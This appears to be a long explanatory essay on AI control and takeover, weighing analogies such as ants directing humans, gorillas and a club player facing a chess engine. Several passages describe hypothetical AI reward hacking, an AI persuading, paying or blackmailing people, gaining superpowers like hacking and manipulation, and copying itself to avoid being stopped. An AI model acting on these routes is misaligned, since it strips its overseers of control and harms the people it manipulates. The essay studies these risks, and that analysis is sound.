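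AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In the usual cautionary tale, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, an outcome any reader can foresee. The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer thinks our position might be like theirs, and that we might never know what had harmed us.

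One safeguard is to let the humans study whatever they like but help the ants only in the old ways. In the third memoir, the humans have learned the basics of infectious disease in their spare time. When a fungus strikes, they soon identify it but do nothing about it. As the colonies die, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time to study. The ants are safe from anteater farms, but they get no benefit from what the humans have learned. Training an AI to copy demonstrations could have this effect, as could a rule against acting on theories that people can't understand.

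The humans in the fourth memoir are only allowed to give advice. They learn to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, and the ants keep full control. Some ants still die, because they can't always avoid a predator even when they know where it is. The humans also fail to explain fungal infections to the ants. Conitzer compares this arrangement with proposals for an AI that only answers questions.

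In the fifth memoir, the humans may act only in ways that the ants can recognise. They turn infected ants away from the colony and keep other ants from following them, although the ants have no idea why. They cannot use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies eventually collapse. Even so, the rule may not prevent cheating, since the humans could steer healthy ants towards anteaters and then satisfy the ants by killing the anteaters at the last moment.

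The ants do far better in the sixth memoir. The Ant Hill is sacred, so the humans may not alter it or move it into space, but they may do anything else to protect it. They fill other planets with laboratories, guard against new diseases and work on steering the Earth to safety as the Sun ages. The ants keep their way of life but have no chance to change it. They might have liked to spread to other planets, even in slightly modified anthills, but the humans aren't free to offer them that. Conitzer also has misgivings about devoting the entire universe to one species on one planet, though he accepts that some people might find the arrangement good enough.

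In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like a few ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for the travellers and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. It has since moved on to what ants would want in Schrödinger's Ant scenarios. The ants can now receive things they could never have asked for, but they have lost their say, because the Council long ago gave up asking them about such things and relies instead on competing theories of how to interpret their behaviour.

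Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. The Council might settle for maximising ant pleasure minus ant pain, but then it would mostly be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. Whether that should worry the ants depends partly on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them. But the right thing might be to let humanity gradually go extinct and to fill the universe with a society of lizards, and Conitzer asks whether people would accept that.

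Several of these arrangements fail because the ants have to understand the method. The humans who could only study, advise or take recognisable actions might have saved many colonies if they had been allowed to use a drug that no ant understood. People often accept treatments they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because patients could tell that it helped. People could similarly ask a superintelligence for results, try its methods on a small scale and stop if they disliked what happened. Ants can't run a trial, so we would have a form of control that they lack. It wouldn't protect us from a harm that appeared only years later, or from an action that nobody could reverse. It is also easy to choose a bad measure of results, as the anteater farms show.

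### The differences Conitzer accepts

Conitzer admits that the ants in his story could never have put humans under their direction, and that humans who lived like this might not have invented spears, let alone written memoirs. He also grants that humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would build a superintelligence. He thinks none of this matters because he is asking what it would be like for ants to direct humans, not how it could come about. He also asks readers to set aside any sympathy for the humans in the memoirs, whose talents go to waste, because he takes no position on whether an AI ought to have its freedom.

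He is right about most of this. An ant's inability to understand an antifungal drug doesn't depend on how humans came to work for it. But a superintelligence's origin could make a big difference to the Council's problem of guessing what ants want from a few signals and from watching them. A machine trained on human writing would have an enormous record of what people want, what they regret and how they changed their minds after learning something new. It might still be unable to tell what people would want from options that nobody has imagined, but it would start with far better evidence than the Council has.

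The memoirs also apply only to an AI that exceeds us roughly as much as we exceed ants. Conitzer suspects that many researchers working on aligning future AI have a less capable system in mind, whether or not they realise it. For example, an AI might be so much better than people at engineering that it could release an organism that killed everyone, even if it understood the world less well than we do in other ways. Or it might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. In that case, people could still contribute to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer sees little reason to expect progress to stop near that level, given how recently humans appeared.

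### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks that no idea is closed to us in principle. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, explicitly rejects the worry that AIs might become so good at thinking that humans would be to them as insects are to humans. His argument goes like this:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
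2. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are universal in this sense.
4. So human brains can think anything that an AI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can equalise speed and memory.

If this is right, the ant comparison fails on its most important point. Humans can create explanations, which ants presumably can't, and there is no further ability of that kind for a superintelligence to gain.

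Deutsch made a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if the limit is speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the limit is supposed to be deeper, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world can't be explained, and so appealing to the supernatural.

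The charge about the supernatural is hasty, because a fact could have a perfectly good explanation that humans can't understand. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, for example, but there is nothing supernatural about it.

The step from computing to understanding is also doubtful. One commenter in the thread imagined calculating a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, with unlimited time and an infinite notebook. The commenter could probably follow every step and still make no sense of the result. Another commenter answered that Deutsch's book doesn't treat computing and explaining as the same thing. That seems fair to the book, but the 2019 essay does go straight from universal computation to the claim that we can think anything an AI can. A universal computer can run any program it is given, but to understand something, a person has to come up with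 the explanation or at least grasp someone else's, and the mathematics of computers doesn't guarantee that people can always do this.

Conitzer doesn't name Deutsch, but he discusses the related view that language, culture and some help from AI let human intelligence reach ever further. He agrees that people still have many things to learn, but doubts that they could eventually understand everything significant. He cites quantum physics as evidence, because he sees little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it after a century.

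This is odd evidence against a view like Deutsch's, since Deutsch and others understood quantum physics well enough to invent a new kind of computer with it. Physicists can predict what a quantum device will do even if they find the theory bizarre, and someone deciding whether to build the device mainly needs the prediction. So the example is good evidence that human intuition has limits, but weak evidence that there are options people couldn't assess. A better example may be impossible to find, for the same reason that Conitzer had to write about ants, so the lack of one is only weak evidence for Deutsch's view.

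Part of the disagreement is about which technology to allow. Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, with no implants or biological enhancement, although people may use AI as a tool that they communicate with in ordinary ways. Deutsch's pencil and paper fit this assumption. But if equalising speed and memory requires rebuilding the brain, both could be right, because people might be able to understand everything only with better brains than they have now.

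Deutsch and Conitzer do agree about the spear carriers in the first memoir. Deutsch thinks that restricting a creative mind to a single course makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties, which is how the ants lose their colonies to disease. He also argues that building a general AI that can't choose its own path would be as immoral as raising a child that way.

### Ideas that take too long

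A commenter in the thread about Deutsch gave an example of an idea that is out of reach without being impossible to understand. The commenter could not have explained to their kindergarten self how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to the physics of semiconductors. The child could have learned to move the symbols around, but would not have understood why or been able to work out the method again after forgetting it. By early high school, the same person could probably have followed the explanation with some extra effort.

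The child could in principle have understood the theory after about ten more years of growing up and going to school. But if the child had to make a decision about semiconductors that afternoon, this would have helped no more than if the child could never understand the theory.

An ant could never understand a human's options, however long it was taught. Whether people would be in the same position with a superintelligence affects how they could control it. If they could never understand some of its ideas, making it wait would achieve nothing, and they would have to either forbid it to act on those ideas or trust it. If they could understand the ideas given enough time, they could keep control by insisting on an explanation before each important decision, though this would cause delays. Suppose a team of experts needs a month to understand one proposal, and the machine produces a hundred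 proposals a month. People would have to reject ninety-nine of them, approve them without understanding them, or find ninety-nine more teams.

Deutsch's argument, even if it succeeds, rules out only a permanent barrier to understanding. He treats limits on speed and memory as minor exceptions, but those limits alone could prevent someone with a deadline from understanding the options in time to give instructions.

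### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers some evidence on what people can learn from a stronger mind, because machines have played it better than people for decades. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in the program that human players didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

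They represented each concept as a set of weights on the artificial neurons in one layer of AlphaZero's network. To find a concept, they took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They then searched for a set of weights, with as few of them nonzero as possible, that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step. They could use those weights to find other positions where the same idea applied.

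This produced many candidates, some of them familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, and checked whether examples of the concept improved its choices in new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Next they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest and left fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

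Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles before trying new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
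|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helped White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. White could later sacrifice the queen and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. A strong player can follow this once someone points it out, but even a world champion may not find it alone.

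The results are encouraging, but the study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think that players of this standard already do so. Even after the teaching, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles. Because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another network could learn, the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people couldn't learn.

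*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and suggests that strong play doesn't always rely on human concepts. The network's early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deeper layers, which drive its best play. People can sometimes understand unfamiliar ideas, as the bishop's detour shows, but someone has to translate them first.

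### Understanding proofs that AI found

Mathematicians had much more of this translating to do in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented faster methods for two famous problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For decades nobody had substantially beaten the textbook methods, and many researchers assumed that nobody could. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, and to find further uses for it.

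The central idea is surprisingly easy to state. A method from 1982 for multiplying certain tables of numbers computes every entry in the answer. These problems need only a small share of the entries, so the new algorithm follows the old method but skips the operations that serve only the unwanted ones. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. Claude's discovery was well beyond what people had managed, but it was close enough to what they knew for two experts to take over and improve.

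Something similar happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October, and Anthropic soon released its own. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible result, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). He recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gave another simpler proof.

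These cases are good evidence that people are not already in the ants' position, at least in mathematics, since no ant has ever simplified a human idea. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might build on its own discoveries for a long time before anyone caught up.

People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Both discoveries came with versions for Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step. People can also check a proof by hand and still not understand it, as Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt that he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He gave up on fully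 understanding some other famous theorems, all proved by humans.

In mathematics this gap is often tolerable, because a theorem's statement is usually much easier to understand than its proof. The gap is a bigger problem for the ants, because nobody could write "this is good for the colony" in a form that a program could check. Writing an equivalent statement for a plan that affects people is no easier.

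There are signs that understanding is falling behind. Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that AI has made it easier to prove theorems and write papers, and that it is hard to tell what an author contributed to a paper AI helped to write. He quotes a statement by a group of theorists urging hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. The signatories evidently no longer assume that authors understand their own papers, though the statement doesn't measure how many fail to.

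The supply of experts also limits how much people can understand. OpenAI arranged for three leading complexity theorists, including both people who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to verify and study its refutation. But OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October alone, and readers complained that they were badly written. People may well be able to understand any one of those papers if they care enough about it, but they will probably take most of them on trust.

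## Humans and gorillas: whether greater intelligence brings control

Gorillas are far closer to humans than ants are, but they have no more control over their future than ants do. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) attributes this to brain size. About 10 million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. The two species share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans evolved much bigger brains and came to dominate the world despite being physically weaker.

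Bostrom compared humans and gorillas in a 2015 radio interview, which *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) quotes in order to attack the comparison. Bostrom said that intelligence accounts for human power over other animals, so machines more intelligent than humans "could be very powerful relative to us". For example, he said, the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. He writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), as quoted in the NZ Herald, that gorillas have "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow.

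In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this the second species argument. He argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

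Katja Grace, who worked out the ants' wages, and two colleagues set out the argument step by step in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). In slightly different words, it runs:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it.
2. The main reason is that humans have greater cognitive abilities.
3. So if something with greater cognitive abilities than humans appears, humans will lose control over the future.
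4. AI will have greater cognitive abilities than humans.

Their version of the third step adds that the future would lose most of its value. But knowing that a machine would be powerful doesn't tell us how it would use that power, so Ngo adds separate premises about goals. He expects AIs to pursue large-scale, long-term goals, and he expects those goals to differ by default from what people want. The earlier questions about indifference and trade concern those premises, not the claim about power.

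### What dependence has meant for gorillas

People have cleared gorillas' forests for farms, timber and mines, and hunters have killed gorillas for meat. Mountain gorillas almost went extinct in the 1980s. Conservationists then raised their numbers to around 1,000, according to Information Matters.

People put more effort into keeping mountain gorillas alive during the recovery than during the decline. The gorillas were no better at defending themselves, and humans were just as intelligent and had better technology. The difference in intelligence may explain why humans got to decide the gorillas' fate, but not why they decided as they did.

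This is a reason to doubt that losing control would necessarily mean extinction. It isn't very reassuring, though, because even gorillas that are doing well depend on human choices they can't influence. A population of 1,000 is still small, and it could fall again if people lost interest or a war stopped the rangers from working.

### Bigger brains before humans

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that took the risk from AI very seriously, Carlsmith (2021) called the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He has since said that he likes the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, and sums it up as a warning that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Part of his reservation is that people will shape the machines they build, whereas apes did not steer human evolution.

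He also doubts that intelligence generally brings control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on them. Grace and her colleagues make the same point about elephants, which don't dominate moths in any obvious sense. Elephants also weaken the brain-size version of the argument, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's.

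The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a historical version of this objection. Bostrom had said that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had come before humans, without any such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

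These examples refute the rule that the more intelligent of two species controls the other. But someone could still argue that intelligence brings control once it passes a threshold that only humans have passed. Davis's earlier animals would then have been getting closer to the threshold without gaining control.

One possible threshold is the ability to keep what previous generations learned. Suppose each generation of a species discovers ten useful things and forgets half of what the last generation knew. Its stock of knowledge, K, levels off when K = 0.5K + 10, at 20 things. If the species becomes twice as inventive, the stock rises only to 40. But if it stays equally inventive and forgets just 1 percent per generation, the stock levels off when K = 0.99K + 10, at 1,000.

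This toy model shows how large gains in cleverness could have little effect for millions of years before a modest gain in memory or teaching had a large one. It also complicates the gorilla comparison. If humans gained control by crossing this threshold, a superintelligence would need some other advantage to gain control over humans, because humans have already crossed it.

### Culture, language and large groups

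Culture is the main alternative to individual brainpower as an explanation of human dominance. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes how badly people cope when they can't learn from a culture. Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations.

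Neanderthals are another problem for explanations based on brainpower alone. Bostrom asked in 2015 why neither Neanderthals nor chimpanzees had "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats and plan around them. This is plausible for chimpanzees, but Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours. If better planning made the difference, it must have come from something other than brain size, such as language or larger social groups.

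Readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued about how much of our power is recent. One thought that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet. Since human brains have changed little in that time, the difference must come almost entirely from accumulated knowledge. Another reader objected that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, while chimpanzees had not. The first agreed that this took intelligence and adaptability, but pointed out that it also took clothing, fire and various stone tools, which people learned from one another how to make.

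Culture can't be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by language and tools, picked up very little of what was around them. Something about human brains lets them absorb a culture. Another commenter listed three candidates from the research literature: handling symbols, building ideas inside other ideas, and sharing intentions so that many people can work towards the same goal.

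All three are mental abilities, so the disagreement is partly about what to call intelligence. Carlsmith's definition includes communicating and cooperating as well as planning and deducing, and intelligence in that sense explains a great deal of human dominance. If intelligence means only the ability to solve problems alone, it explains much less, and a machine that was very intelligent in this narrower sense might never gain control of anything.

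AI systems already have some of what made humans powerful. Language models can use language, and their training text contains knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years. They lack some of the knowledge that people teach by demonstration and never write down, although this matters less if they can work with people who have it.

AIs may be better than humans at passing knowledge on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, addresses the objection that a lone genius can't do much. It suggests picturing an AI in a server farm as whole villages of Einsteins instead of one colossal Einstein. Each one could quickly pass what it learned to all the others, and they could add fully trained members by copying themselves onto new computers. In the toy model, they would forget almost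 nothing between generations.

It is less clear that AIs would cooperate. Copies of a program can exchange information easily, but they might have different instructions or work for rival owners. They would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they might be worse at correcting one another than a group of people with different backgrounds. But AIs wouldn't have to cooperate perfectly to be formidable. Carlsmith points out that human corporations, which can already do much more than individuals, depend on human abilities and follow human values in important ways, whereas a corporation made up entirely of AIs would not have to.

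The biggest difference between gorillas and people facing a superhuman intelligence is that people can write things down, form an alliance of a million members and study how the stronger side works. Conflicts between human societies are a better comparison in this respect, because both sides have language and culture. MIRI notes that even small differences in technology have often given one group of humans a decisive advantage over another. So language and culture don't guarantee that a society keeps control of its future.

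But some of the losers in those conflicts copied their conquerors' weapons, found allies and eventually regained their independence. They could do this because the two sides differed in what they had learned and built, not in their ability to learn. People might similarly use AI systems they trust to keep up with ones they don't. Without such systems, people would probably fall further behind any machines that learned faster than they could.

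### A cat, some emus and a mosquito

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words, Cegłowski objects that greater intelligence often doesn't get you what you want. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can study the cat's behaviour for as long as he likes, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski denies that choosing a disabled man is cheating, because an AI on a server would at first have no body and would have to persuade people to help it.

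He then gives the problem to Einstein, who he says was burly and muscular. Einstein might win, but he would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat could put up a good fight.

The third example involves a whole society and its technology. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The emus scattered, the soldiers killed far fewer than they had hoped, and the army gave up. Cegłowski describes this as a war that the emus won with guerrilla tactics.

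MIRI answers the Hawking example by pointing out that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. Even without a body, it could also trade stocks, send emails, make phone calls and rent more computers. Einstein wouldn't need force either if he had time to train the cat with rewards. More importantly, people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning, so someone can persuade, pay or blackmail them using only words.

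This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would be powerless without a body. It also weakens Cegłowski's suggestion that a superintelligence might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat, because an AI could learn from human writing, while we have no such record from cats.

But hired help is a source of power that other people can take away. Hawking's assistant could refuse to touch the cat, and a bank could close the account that pays the assistant. An AI that depends on people to act for it needs at least some of them to keep cooperating, either willingly or without knowing what they are helping with. Gorillas have no such leverage over humans, because humans don't need gorillas to do anything for them. People would lose this leverage once machines could do the physical work themselves.

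As for the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the side that is better at learning. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. The emu campaign fits this pattern better than Cegłowski's joke suggests. It was a small cull in a farming district, not an all-out attempt to exterminate a species. Although the emus beat the army, they had no control over what Australians tried later, which included bounties and fences.

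MIRI's best example is the mosquito, which flies quickly and lays thousands of eggs. Scientists can give male mosquitoes a gene that makes them father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same. Suppose there are 100 females, half of the males carry the gene, and each female leaves two surviving offspring. The 50 females that mate with carriers have 100 sons and no daughters. The other 50 have 50 sons and 50 daughters. The next generation has 50 females, and two thirds of its males are carriers. The generation after that has about 17 females, and the following one has about three.

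Real populations don't collapse this neatly, since the surviving young may do better when fewer mosquitoes compete for food. MIRI claimed only that the method could drive a species extinct. The example still shows how knowledge can make an opponent's strengths irrelevant, because a mosquito's speed doesn't help if its own sons are spreading the gene.

Rats and mosquitoes are still common, so people can't do whatever they like to other species. MIRI thinks that humans could probably engineer a disease that killed every rat, but that people worry about what else the disease would do. They are cautious partly because they share the rats' environment and get their food from it. A machine that needed neither clean air nor food would have less reason to be careful.

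Cegłowski's examples show that the more intelligent side can fail in a particular encounter, especially if it has little time, few tools and nobody to help. They are a useful warning against assuming that a machine would win simply because it was smarter. MIRI's examples show that the advantage can grow over years of study and invention. But they are all about humans, who already had laboratories, factories and millions of people to work in them. An AI would have to gain the use of these things by taking them from people who could notice and object.

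### From doing tasks well to having power

Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, thinks that people who use the gorilla comparison usually skip this step. The comparison conveys helplessness without showing which abilities would make people helpless. Brock asks for an account of what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. He complains that speakers instead treat "better at a task", "generally smarter" and "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" as the same claim.

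*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, warns that excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere. Grace and her colleagues note that calculators are better at sums than any human but don't dominate anyone. However, the philosophy paper also warns sceptics that even the most capable AI may sometimes fail at something that looks obvious, so a silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

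*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) compares intelligence scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Like any ranking of minds, the scale shows order but not how far apart the ranked things are. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

The example weakens the gorilla argument less than Brock might like. Ranking minerals by hardness is enough to tell whether diamond will scratch corundum. A ranking of minds would be just as useful if it recorded which could take control from which, but nobody builds intelligence tests that way. Someone still has to show that a test of mathematics or memory, for example, predicts who would win a struggle for power, though it might.

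Several writers have tried to supply what Brock asks for. Carlsmith's argument is limited to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans and understand what they would gain from power over people, and a calculator does none of these things.

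Bostrom's book, as *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning strategy
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing technology
- making money

An AI has one of these only if it is substantially more capable in that area than the rest of civilisation combined. This is a much higher bar than beating the best individual. A machine could be the world's best hacker and still lose to all the security teams trying to stop it, particularly if they had good AI systems of their own.

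Russell has described a route to control that needs no weapons. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports Russell's remark that history's dictators had no laser eyeballs and "achieved power through speech". AI can already speak directly to billions of people. Persuasion is probably the most realistic route for a machine without a body, but dictators also needed parties, police and officials to carry out their orders. Speech gave them power because enough people obeyed and the rest couldn't organise against them. Being more persuasive than any human would help a machine reach that position but wouldn't guarantee it.

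So Brock's objection works against the gorilla comparison on its own, but not against the longer arguments that people sometimes use the comparison to introduce. He also stresses that an AI can choose actions that lead to a goal without feeling anything about it, and that resisting interruption wouldn't prove that it feared death. Both points are true, but neither makes the machine less dangerous, because a system that copied itself to other computers to finish a task would be hard to stop whether or not it felt anything.

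In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied how guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* argue about AI. They used language models to extract the reasoning from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026 and to group arguments that relied on the same mechanism. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic.

Most pessimists on the programme based their case on more than AI's greater intelligence. Only six lines of argument, from four speakers, relied on the gap in intelligence itself. In these, AI surpasses humans and can then predict and exploit them, so humans can no longer control it, bargain with it or compete with it. Twelve speakers argued, 14 times in all, that an AI would have goals that conflict with human welfare.

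Brock may still be right about his own podcasts, which probably had less technical guests. The counts also depend on how the language models sorted the arguments. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 extracted arguments and neither had reservations about 196 of them, but they checked only the extraction. A guest who mentioned gorillas while making a point about goals might have ended up in the larger group.

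Koçak and colleagues also identified where the optimists' and pessimists' reasoning first diverged. On existential risk, 40 percent of these initial disagreements were about causes, although causal claims made up only 29 percent of the premises. Claims about current facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the initial disagreements. The gorilla argument fits this pattern, since both sides can agree that gorillas depend on humans and still disagree about why. Three of the optimistic speakers argued that a system can be highly intelligent without being free to act as it likes, and that the danger would come from losing control of it rather than from its intelligence.

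## A chess player facing an engine: predicting the result without the moves

A club player facing a modern chess engine can correctly expect to lose without having much idea which moves the engine will make. The rules of chess establish how skill leads to victory, so the player doesn't need a separate theory of it. People who write about superintelligence often use this example as a model of what we can know about a mind we can't follow.

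The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge held that fictional characters "cannot be significantly smarter than their authors", a rule that the FAQ entry *What is Vinge's principle?* applies to AI. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes be wrong or unsure about its next move.

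In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He says he is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he could only pick the best one he could find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. By his account, believing that Kasparov is stronger means expecting him to win.

A player facing a chess engine can predict the result far more reliably than the moves. Suppose a club player can guess an engine's next move 40 percent of the time, and the game lasts 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.4 to the power of 40, or about one in eight quadrillion. The same player can be 99 percent sure of losing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that as a program gets better, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their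 outcome.

### Why the goal has to be known

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the chance of the ball bouncing left or right at every pin, you can work out that it will end up at the bottom. But knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves doesn't tell you that he will beat Yudkowsky unless you also know that he is trying to win.

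Suppose a dummy player picks each move at random, weighted by the club player's own estimates of what the engine will do. The club player would find the dummy's next move exactly as hard to guess as the engine's, but the dummy would blunder constantly and lose to the engine. When the engine makes a move the club player didn't expect, it is usually better than the one the player had in mind. The player can expect this only because the engine is playing to win.

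If the engine's programmers had told it to get itself checkmated as fast as possible, it would be extremely good at that too. A spectator who knew how strong it was, but not what it was aiming for, would confidently predict the wrong result. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to.

Engineers who approve a system more capable than themselves have to rely on this kind of knowledge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to an AI that designs its own successor. The AI would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would see, think or do.

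### How sure should the club player be?

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into a prediction. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. If your opponent leads by 200 points it falls to 0.24, and at 400 points it is 0.09. If the lead is 800 points, then 10^(800/400) is 100, and the expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. That amounts to one win or two draws in about a hundred games.

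Published ratings put the best engine roughly 800 points above the best human. Magnus Carlsen has been rated around 2,840 in recent years, and Stockfish, the strongest engine, is somewhere above 3,600 on the engine rating lists. So the Elo formula seems to predict that Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games.

These two ratings are hard to compare because they come from different pools of players. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody in a pool would leave every prediction within it unchanged. Ratings from different pools are comparable only if enough games link the pools, and the engines on those lists mostly play one another.

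Comparing ratings from different lists can cause a large error, as one chess program shows. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports results for a version of this open-source engine that starts without its queen, against opponents who start without a knight. Its performance rating was 2582 based on its human opponents' blitz (fast chess) ratings from the international chess federation (FIDE), 2614 based on their FIDE ratings for slow chess, 2860 based on their Lichess blitz ratings, and 3036 based on their Chess.com blitz ratings. The highest and lowest figures describe the same program but are 454 points apart, a gap that would normally predict a score of 93 percent for the higher-rated player.

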